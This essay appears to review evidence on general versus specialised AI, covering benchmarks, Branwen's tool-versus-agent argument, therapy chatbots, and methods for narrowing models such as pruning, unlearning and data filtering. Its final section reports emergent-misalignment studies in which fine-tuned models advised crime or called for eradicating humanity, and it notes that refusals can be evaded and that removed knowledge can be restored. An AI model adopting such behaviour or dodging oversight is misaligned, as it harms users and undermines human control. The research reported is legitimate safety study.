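In 2023 many researchers assumed that a model needed special medical training to excel at medicine. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special medical training, with Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned for medicine. The main test had 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 answered 81.4% correctly when given a simple prompt with five worked examples, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2.

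They then tried a more elaborate method. For each exam question, their software found the five most similar questions in a separate training set and showed them to GPT-4, along with reasoning that GPT-4 had previously written for them. The software then asked GPT-4 the exam question five times, shuffling the answer options, and took the most common answer. GPT-4's score rose to 90.2%, and it equalled or beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine medical question sets in the study.

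Both models are now obsolete, and the comparison didn't isolate the effect of specialisation. Google and OpenAI had started from different general models, so GPT-4 may have been stronger to begin with. The winning method also used exam questions with known answers, which are a kind of specialised data. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Nori and colleagues warned that exam scores don't show how a model would perform in a clinic.

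OpenAI later compared its own models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI adapted o1, a general reasoning model, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The adapted version, o1-ioi, had extra training in programming and a procedure that engineers had designed by hand. The procedure split each problem into its separately scored parts, generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part, grouped the programs that behaved alike, and ranked the groups to choose 50 programs to submit.

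In the contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about average for the human contestants. OpenAI then gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the hand-built procedure. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal mark of about 360. During training, o3 had developed its own method of checking answers. For hard problems, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two programs' answers.

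Specialising had still helped the older model. On Codeforces, a contest site that rates programmers, the extra training and the hand-built procedure together raised o1's rating from 1,673 to 2,214. But o3 reached 2,724. It had more training than o1 and some fresher data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of generality, but it does show that a general successor can overtake a specialised system within months.

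Specialisation did better in 2026. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) further trained two general models on contest problems. The models were made by the researchers' employer, the chip company Nvidia, and have 30 billion and 550 billion internal weights. The table gives each model's percentage score with one attempt per problem. The other two tests are the 2025 finals of the ICPC (a university contest) and LiveCodeBench Pro (a collection of contest problems).

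| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Nvidia model, general | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Small Nvidia model, specialised | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Large Nvidia model, general | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Large Nvidia model, specialised | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM 5.2, general | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

The specialised small model beat a general model eighteen times its size on the IOI problems and came close on the other two tests. This result favours specialisation, particularly for anyone who has to pay for the computing. But GLM 5.2, a general model from a Chinese company, beat both specialised models on all three tests. Specialising also helped the large model much less than the small one, partly because the large model was already good and received less of the extra training.

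The specialised models also got much of their skill from a general one. Ficek and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write 1.2 million worked solutions to train the small model. The small model outscored DeepSeek-V4-Flash on LiveCodeBench Pro but not on the other two tests.

For the 2026 olympiad, the same team built a version of the large model specifically for the contest. It submitted programs in rounds and used the scores from each round to improve the next. It scored 535.4 out of 600 under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the human contestants, the best of whom scored 498.27. This is the strongest recent result for a specialised system, but the system competed only against people, so the result doesn't show how GLM 5.2 or another leading general model would have done with the same procedure.

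In mathematics, general models have solved problems that defeated specialists for decades. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a carefully spaced grid. An OpenAI model disproved this in 2026 by finding an infinite family of better arrangements. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a language model trained for general reasoning.

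In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, while working with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The proof was too long for anyone to read, so independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. A general model did work that no narrow system had managed, and people could rely on the result because very narrow software had checked it.

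The mathematical results show that a model can do original mathematics without being built for it. They do not show that a specialised system would have failed, because none competed. In the other contests, the "specialists" were general models with extra training rather than systems trained from scratch for one task, such as Transpara or AlphaFold. These contests suggest that tuning improves a given model but that a stronger general model may soon catch up, so a buyer who pays for a specialised language model should expect to repeat the tuning.

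### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if general models were only tools, people would be constantly tempted to let them act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outperform tools, so people will choose them.

The economic part of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much speeding up one part can speed up the whole. If human approval takes a fraction *h* of a job's time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the job only 1/*h* times as fast. In Branwen's example, a person supervising a trading program causes half of the delay in its decisions, so improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

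The person also becomes more of a bottleneck as the software improves. Suppose a program takes ten seconds to sort a repair request and a clerk takes another ten to approve the result, which is half the total time. If a new version of the program takes one second, the clerk accounts for ten of the remaining eleven seconds, and any large further saving has to come from the clerk's step.

Human approval of a system's choices may also stop improving the results. In a form of chess that lets players consult computers, people in the late 1990s chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By about 2007, Branwen writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He adds that people rarely want advice for its own sake, since a driver who asks for directions is trying to reach a destination.

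Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem, when to look something up and which experiment to run next. Medical trials benefit similarly when researchers can stop them early or move patients to the treatment that seems to be working. He offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can match any tool by only answering, and it can do better whenever acting helps.

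The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act. It also compares only the best each kind of system could do. A buyer also has to consider the worst each could do, because an agent that can spend the council's money can fail in ways that a program returning a label cannot.

o3 supports Branwen's argument that acting makes a system more intelligent. It became a better programmer partly by writing and running tests of its own work, which is a form of action, but it ran those tests in a sealed-off computing environment. A system can therefore gain much of the benefit of acting while it thinks without any power over the outside world, and a rule could permit actions inside such an environment while restricting those outside it. Only the economic argument explains why companies would want to let systems act outside it.

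Some of Branwen's examples, such as trading programs and military drones, are narrow agents. His argument is still relevant to how general systems need to be, because long jobs usually combine several kinds of work. An agent that arranges a repair has to understand the tenant's message, compare quotes, check a calendar and write to the contractor. People who want the whole job done without supervision need a system with more than one skill.

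Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects continued pressure to adopt them.

### Hundreds of millions of users, and one closed app

By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.). People adopted these systems faster than they had adopted personal computers. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

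These figures show that people use general systems, not that they prefer them to specialised ones. Mental health is a better test because purpose-built products existed before ChatGPT. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 48.7% of 499 US adults with mental health conditions had turned to tools like ChatGPT for help. The participants were recruited online and don't represent the whole population. A nationally representative survey from late 2025 found that 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults had asked AI chatbots for mental health advice.

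Woebot was one of the best-known purpose-built products. It appeared on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and led people through conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches them to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. It followed scripts instead of composing its own replies. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave "breakthrough" status to the company's planned treatment for postpartum depression (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). The company retired the app on 30 June 2025.

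Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed regulation for the chatbot's shutdown. She told the health journalist Mario Aguilar that the company couldn't sustain the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. Aguilar (2025) reports in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* that this had been a problem even before the company considered adding generative AI. The FDA had also given developers no guidance on testing products built on large language models. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) summarises her view that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it.

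Competition from general chatbots probably contributed to the closure. Golden and Aboujaoude attribute it to regulatory uncertainty and a wider preference for generative systems. A blog post, *Woebot (2017–2025)*, quotes Darcy as saying that the new wave of conversational AI "hastened" the end, although this is a second-hand account. The company had anticipated this change and ran a randomised trial of a generative version of its product, which Campellone, Flom and colleagues describe in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*.

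Woebot struggled partly because it had a stated purpose, so it is a poor example of a narrow product that lost simply because a general one worked better. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a treatment for depression, but a general chatbot can host the same conversations without claiming to treat anyone. The law firm Steptoe counts more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices with FDA authorisation and none for mental health, even though one annual ranking put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI in 2025. If rules apply only to products that declare a medical purpose, they push people towards products that make no medical claims.

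Developers' ethical concerns can have a similar effect. Fortune (2025) reported that the founder of Yara, another AI therapy app, closed it after deciding it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems. The founder said the problem was "too big for a small startup". People who might have used Yara could still turn to ChatGPT.

The popularity of general chatbots also doesn't show that they give better help. Golden and Aboujaoude cite tests in which widely used models responded inappropriately to about one in five sensitive prompts, while licensed therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time.

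Some products have survived by combining the two approaches. Wysa, an early rival to Woebot, now uses generative AI inside a fixed framework. UpDoc, an FDA-cleared diabetes app, uses a language model to talk to patients, but a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose within a plan set by the patient's doctor. The clearance is narrow, as Steptoe points out, but it shows that a company can get FDA clearance for a product that uses a language model if the model doesn't make the dangerous decision.

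### Competition between companies and between countries

A company that keeps its AI narrow, or keeps a person in charge of each decision, may lose business to a competitor that does neither. The companies that build AI face the same pressure. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that laboratories are making their systems more autonomous because users want it and it makes business sense. The site accompanies a book that argues against building superintelligence, so the argument isn't meant to promote agents.

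A law can remove this disadvantage by binding every company in a market. If no insurer may let AI reject a claim without human approval, no insurer loses customers by obeying. Foreign companies may still escape the law, and governments worry about foreign armies even more. Branwen describes how the US Air Force struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its drones, and how by 2019 the Pentagon had moved in its papers from promising human control towards weapons whose decisions people could audit afterwards. He attributes the change to a wish to stay ahead of Russia and China.

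The programming contests show how hard it would be for one country to restrict general models alone. DeepSeek and GLM are Chinese models whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download, and an American chip company used one of them to train its own model. If the United States stopped its companies from releasing broad models, Americans could still get capable ones from abroad. Aguirre answers that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. Even if that is true of superintelligence, it gives a government no reason to hold back ordinary general models, which its rivals can use profitably without losing control of them.

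Competition is much weaker in the public services that Relins and Birks have in mind. A police force that refuses to use general models won't lose its area to a neighbouring force that does. It may face pressure from its budget, ministers or staff who use chatbots anyway, but a government could resist those pressures if it wanted to. The argument that limits can't last is therefore strongest for trading, warfare and the AI industry, and weakest for the services where the case for narrow tools rests on testing.

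### The reply that specialisation wins

Competition can also favour specialists. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue that markets select AI systems much as natural selection acts on animals. An animal suited to many environments rarely has the best traits for any one of them. They likewise expect customers to abandon AI that is too expensive or too inaccurate for the job.

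Goldfeder and colleagues' central argument is about limited resources. A developer who divides a fixed budget *B* equally among *n* tasks can spend only *B*/*n* on each, which approaches zero as *n* grows. A developer who spends the whole budget on one task should therefore do better at it. Training on several tasks can also hurt performance if the tasks pull the model's weights in different directions, which researchers call negative transfer. Their main example of success is AlphaFold, whose designers chose the data, architecture and tests with protein structure in mind. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict protein structure as well.

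The calculation assumes that money spent on one task does nothing for the others. Related tasks often share underlying skills, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, so broad training can improve a narrow skill. The budgets aren't equal in practice either. Customers with thousands of different needs pay for general models, and no market for a single task could raise as much. A small share of a general model's budget may be more than a specialized model's entire budget.

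They also point out that many general models are specialised internally. These models send each piece of input to a few of their many components, so only a small part of the network processes it. Nvidia's 30-billion-weight model, for example, uses about 3 billion weights at a time. This is good evidence that specialisation saves computation, but for a customer or a regulator, the product is still one system that accepts any request.

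Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that people aren't general. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest chess player in history, but computers beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning the ability to act well in every possible environment. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems and feel general because they can't see the rest.

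Both sides can be right, because human abilities cover a tiny part of all possible problems but a large part of the problems that humans care about. Buyers care about the second group, so the dispute about brains is little help in choosing software. The programming results are more useful, because they support the claim that concentrating on a task improves a given model but count against the claim that the specialised model will beat every general one.

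Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as a goal, meaning a system that could learn to outperform people at any human task and at useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, and they expect it to begin with broad self-supervised training. A system able to master any job quickly is about as general as a system could be, so they aren't defending narrow AI in the usual sense. Their argument can be used to support building an excellent protein model, but not to support keeping AI limited.

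### Small models inside agents, and Microsoft's programme

Specialisation may also return inside general products. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argue that most steps an agent takes are repetitive and limited, such as extracting a date from an email or formatting a command. They argue that a small model can do these steps well enough, and estimate that running one costs ten to thirty times less than running a large model. They suggest that companies record what their agents do, group similar steps together, and fine-tune a small model for each group. A large general model would still handle open-ended conversation and unfamiliar problems.

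Nvidia would profit if cheaper agents became more common, because it sells the chips that run models of every size and publishes small models of its own. The savings are also only an estimate of what companies could achieve. But the results from Ficek and colleagues, who also work for Nvidia, make the idea more plausible, since their small model improved a great deal after training on one kind of problem.

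This approach suits the bank in the break-even example but not the council, because an agent that performs the same step millions of times soon repays the cost of training a small model for it. The agent would be cheaper, and engineers could test each component on its own step, much as Drexler hoped for his separate services, but this wouldn't limit what the whole agent can do.

Microsoft has promoted specialisation for safety as well as performance. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a team to pursue what he called humanist superintelligence. He described systems that would focus on particular problems, stay within limits and avoid a high degree of autonomy, and he named medical diagnosis as an early goal. The announcement matters because one of the largest AI companies evidently thought superhuman ability in one field was worth selling.

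Microsoft's earlier work on diagnosis shows how much such a programme can depend on general models. The diagnostic system it presented in June 2025 coordinated existing language models to act like a panel of doctors, and it performed best with OpenAI's o3. The procedure around the model was specialised, but the model itself was general. Microsoft also continued to sell Copilot, a general assistant, so its announced commitment to building domain-specific systems did not mean giving up broad ones.

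### Whether people want generality or results

Most of the evidence suggests that people want particular tasks done and choose general models because those models do them well, cheaply or without waiting for approval. Radiologists use narrow software where it finds cancers. Mathematicians who use a general model to search for a proof still want a narrow program to check it. Branwen's own examples also support this, since a driver who wants to reach a destination doesn't care what else the car can do.

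Breadth has its own value when people can't predict what they will need. A council could buy a tool for each of its ten largest jobs, but it couldn't list the hundreds of small ones that come up once or twice a year. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a debt may go on to ask about a letter to the bank, and then about trouble sleeping. Three separate products would make that conversation harder, even if each was better at its own part. Aguirre's claim that tools could supply nearly everything people want from AI is more plausible for broad, passive tools than for narrow ones.

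A limit on scope is therefore most likely to last where a task is common, well defined and valuable enough to pay for a specialised tool, and where the law is at least as strict with general products that do the same job. Breast screening meets most of these conditions, but everyday writing, advice and office work meet very few. People told to use only narrow tools for that work will often have none to use.

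## Can a capable AI system be made narrow and kept narrow?

A limit on scope is useful only if engineers can build it and other people can't easily undo it. This is easiest when a system has never learned anything outside its task, as with Transpara. Language models are harder to limit because their developers train them on almost every subject before anyone decides what they are for. Engineers who want a narrow language model can train one on a single subject from the start, cut down a general model, keep certain subjects out of its training, or teach it to refuse requests outside its job.

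### Training on one task from the start

Some skills may be very hard to learn in isolation. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) showed this with an artificial puzzle about odd and even numbers.

Each puzzle consists of a row of ones and zeros and a few switches. Each switch stands for a subtask that uses certain positions in the row. The answer is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of ones and 0 if they hold an even number. When several switches are on, the network must count the ones across all of their positions together. It must learn from examples which positions belong to which switch.

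Here is a small version, with two switches and the row 1 0 1 1 0 1:

| Switches on | Positions that count | Digits there | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2, 5, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | All six | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 0 |

A network that has already learned A and B can take a shortcut on the last line. It adds their two answers (1 + 1 = 2) and returns 0 because the total is even.

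The real experiment used rows of 64 digits and four switches, each tied to four positions in the row, so the combined task depended on 16 digits. When the training examples included the four simple subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task within two billion examples, and those that succeeded typically needed no more than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it within the same limit. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing, because the last digit can always flip the answer, so training without the simple subtasks gives almost no sign of progress.

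If real skills build on one another like this, a developer who wants one advanced skill may have to teach a broad range of simpler ones first. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and don't know how often real tasks behave this way. They point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. AlphaFold and Transpara, both valuable systems, also learned from data in their own fields. The council's repairs tool is a more doubtful case, because old repair requests may not teach it to recognise an emergency like the fizzing bathroom light.

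Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, argue for language models that learn a single subject. They take the word "monotropic" from a theory of autism in which attention concentrates on a few interests. A monotropic model, in their definition, meets four conditions:

- Its developers deliberately restrict its training to one domain.
- They aim for the best performance there and accept failure elsewhere.
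- The training data comes from validated physical, mathematical or logical models.
- The system behaves predictably inside its domain and is plainly incompetent outside it.

One example, Mini-Enedina, analyses how rotating shafts in machinery bend and wear out. It has 37.5 million weights, a tiny number for a language model. It learned from 60,000 problems in Portuguese, each with a worked solution that conventional engineering software had calculated and checked. On 6,000 new problems, all of its answers had the right structure and passed an automatic check on their numbers. It was less reliable at stopping, and ended its answer correctly on only 85% of the hardest problems.

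The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, and no engineer assessed the answers. Leitão Filho and colleagues also didn't compare Mini-Enedina with a general model fine-tuned on the same examples, so the results don't show that narrow training made it more accurate. Conventional software produced all the solutions, and an engineer could use that software directly, so the model mainly adds the ability to accept a problem in ordinary language.

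The Mini-Enedina paper bases its safety argument on a sum across subjects. Each subject's risk is the chance that a user asks about it, multiplied by the model's error rate and by the harm an error would do. A model that rarely errs in its own subject and refuses all others has a low total. But Mini-Enedina doesn't refuse questions about history or literature; it answers with repetitive, incoherent text. This is less likely to mislead anyone than a fluent falsehood, and it shows that a language model can be truly narrow. A repairs service would still need a way to recognise questions the model can't handle.

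### Cutting down a general model

Developers who start from a general model don't have to teach a skill in isolation, because the model has already learned the simpler skills it builds on. The difficulty is removing the skills that the narrow system doesn't need.

One method, pruning, deletes parts of a trained network. Engineers estimate how much worse the network would do at the chosen task without each component, such as an artificial neuron. They delete the components that matter least, then train the network a little more to recover the lost performance.

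Michaud and colleagues found that skills often share components, which makes it hard to remove one skill cleanly while keeping another. They trained networks on two separate families of puzzles, then pruned the networks as heavily as they could without losing the ability to solve the first family. After a little more training, some networks could still partly solve the second. The amount of overlap between the two skills depended heavily on the random numbers used to set up each network.

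They got a cleaner result by preparing the network before pruning it. They gave it extra training on the puzzles they wanted to keep, with a penalty for every neuron in use. The training minimised

error on the wanted puzzles + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the neurons' weights),

where a neuron's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A neuron survives this only if it reduces the error by enough to justify its cost. Afterwards, however much or little they pruned the network, they couldn't recover the unwanted skill.

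They then tried pruning a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, while keeping its ability to predict Python code. For a given size and accuracy, pruning and retraining needed much less data than training a small model from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama model. However, after some further training, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that mattered least for Python. The model apparently has no separate set of "Python neurons", or at least none that this method can find.

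Michaud and colleagues found an efficient way to make a small model that is good at Python, but they didn't test what else their pruned language models could do. The Python model may still retain unrelated knowledge, such as how to cook. Their pruning method was also simple, and a better one might separate skills more cleanly. They think success may depend on what general ability consists of. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, engineers should be able to extract the ones they want. If it relies on a single method of reasoning for everything, an equally strong narrow system may be much harder to make.

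Unlearning, by contrast, tries to remove one specific ability and keep everything else. In one version, engineers train the model to do worse on the unwanted subject while still doing well on others. This can almost completely stop the model from showing the ability, but the ability usually remains in the model.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small language models trained on English and Korean. They trained one to copy a model that had been trained only on English, until the two gave almost identical outputs. They then trained both on Korean text, and the copy learned Korean much faster. Its outputs had stopped showing any knowledge of Korean, but much of that knowledge was evidently still in its weights.

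Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They therefore suggest suppressing the ability by unlearning, then distilling the result into a fresh network, which learns the old network's behaviour but not the suppressed ability. Developers often distil models anyway to make them cheaper to run, so the extra step might cost them little.

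A less expensive variant damages the old network instead of replacing it. It mixes the weights with random noise:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise.

The setting α controls how much of the network is damaged, from none at 0 to almost all near 1. The damaged network then learns to copy the outputs it gave before the damage. At the strongest setting, this made the ability as hard to restore as retraining the model on perfectly filtered data would have. It took 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining, and developers had to label only 0.01% of the training data. Those figures come from small models and simple targets, such as Korean or multiplication, but the method also helped on a more realistic test of weapons-related knowledge.

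### Leaving knowledge out

A developer can also keep a subject out of the training data, so that there is nothing to remove later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They searched every document for words on a list. The stricter version of their filter dropped any document with at least two of these words, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier to decide whether to drop some of those documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

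The resulting models had 6.9 billion weights. They did no better than chance on one form of a test on the filtered subject, and as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers concede this is not a lot of training in absolute terms. They think good data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, since the dataset and test questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to create.

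Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A narrow tool with web search could likewise look up much of what its developers had left out. Another technique, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of a subject, and it did stop models from using the passage. But training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, whereas filtered models given the same training still lacked the knowledge. A hospital that trained a circuit-broken model on its own records could therefore remove the protection by accident.

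Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for habits. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and sometimes got models that were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests can develop without any particular document.

Later work has made filtering more precise. If a history article contains two sentences about surgery, filtering whole documents means either keeping those sentences or losing the history. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology and other subjects. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical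 text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology but had no measurable loss in other subjects.

Any filter makes mistakes, and a large model can learn from the few documents that slip through. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that one classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Their method reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject. Examples labelled as biology can change only the reserved weights. Once those weights start to specialise, what the model learns from unlabelled biology tends to collect there too. After training, the developers set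 the reserved weights to zero to remove that knowledge.

They tested this on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of other knowledge, it lost more biology than models trained on filtered data did, although it needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of training, compared with 13 million after ordinary unlearning. It also took 92 million after strict filtering, so the method preserves more of the model's other knowledge than strict filtering does but is no harder to reverse.

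The most recent approach combines filtering with unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 steps of normal training, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. At about one billion weights, it needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers, while a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. This improvement was about twentyfold, and it grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens the model was trained on, so this protection would delay someone with a collection of medical papers but not stop them. The 2.09 million isn't comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which came from a larger model, a narrower subject and a different test.

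All of these experiments produce a general model with one subject missing, which is almost the opposite of a narrow system. That may be what a government worried about biological weapons wants. It is much less useful to a council that wants a tool only for repairs, because the developer would have to list every other subject and remove each one. The developer could instead filter out everything except repairs, but that amounts to training on one task from the start, and the model might then lack the simpler skills the task depends on.

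### Refusals and wrappers

An easier option is to keep a general model's abilities and train it to decline requests outside its job. Rathi and Radford tested this on one subject, health. They trained their 1.8-billion-weight chat models to refuse health questions and answer others normally, then gave them new questions of both kinds.

The model that had never learned from medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it rarely refused anything else. The model with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the first model could decide easily because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This explanation implies a limit, because filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling one branch of medicine from another. This kind of training might therefore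 produce a model that refuses all medical questions, but not one that answers questions about neurology and refuses those about infections.

These models were small, and their task was to avoid one subject rather than stay within one. The result doesn't give a failure rate for a commercial assistant that is supposed to discuss only housing repairs. An organisation can estimate this rate by sending the assistant several hundred off-topic requests and counting how many it answers. It should also count how many genuine repair requests the assistant refuses, since an assistant could pass the first test by refusing almost everything.

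A wrapper can be much stricter if ordinary software enforces it. If the council's general model is supposed to return only a label, a few lines of code can discard any other answer. Nobody can get a poem or a legal opinion out of such a tool, though the model can still pick the wrong label. This approach doesn't work for free text, because no simple rule separates advice about damp from advice about suing the landlord. A wrapper for free text has to rely on instructions that the model might not follow or on a second model that checks the first.

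Determined people can often get round refusals, instructions and filters. This may not matter much for a repairs service, since a tenant who wants a poem can get one elsewhere. It matters more if the model has access to other tenants' records or has dangerous knowledge that is hard to find. Even a wrapper that nobody gets round would not solve the problems of bias and explanation that Relins and Birks describe.

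### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning a general model for one job can also change how it behaves outside that job. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security weakness. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that called for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

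Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote sets of good and bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any one of the bad sets made it misbehave on other subjects too. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked how to make money quickly. Models trained on the good advice did not become misaligned. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers instead of showing it examples.

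The damage was easy to repair in their tests. After training on about 200 examples of good behaviour, the model that had learned to write insecure code no longer showed any misalignment. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a 2026 paper, cites work in which three common remedies reduced the problem but concealed part of it. It reports that the repaired models could still misbehave in some contexts, including ones that seemed harmless.

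How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 sets of bad examples. They tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the subject of the training. If a model misbehaved at rate *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, its score was

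(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, because it had moved halfway from its starting point to the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. Models trained on good answers to the same questions scored close to zero.

The results at both extremes need some caution. Ministral also became less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of the network to change its behaviour. The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging, but Domingues and colleagues didn't find a consistent trend by age. They also showed that the usual test, with only eight questions, can miss the problem. After training on insecure code, the models' average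 score on that test was zero, even though discrimination had increased.

Smaller studies also suggest that the effect is far from universal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that one attempt to replicate it found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary conversation. Five showed almost no general misalignment, and the sixth misbehaved in 18% of its answers.

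Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to toxic characters in its training text. Strengthening that pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. On this account, a model trained on bad advice about cars learns to act like a bad person on every subject, not only to give bad advice about cars.

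Li, Dai and colleagues reject that explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They measured how similar each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representations. The less similar a question was, the less the fine-tuned model misbehaved on it, with an average correlation of −0.73. When they simply told a model to play an evil character, its behaviour showed no such pattern. Rewriting the same bad advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, also cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average.

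If Li and colleagues are right, the requests most at risk are those most like the training data, so a developer could predict them before training. A narrow product will receive many such requests.

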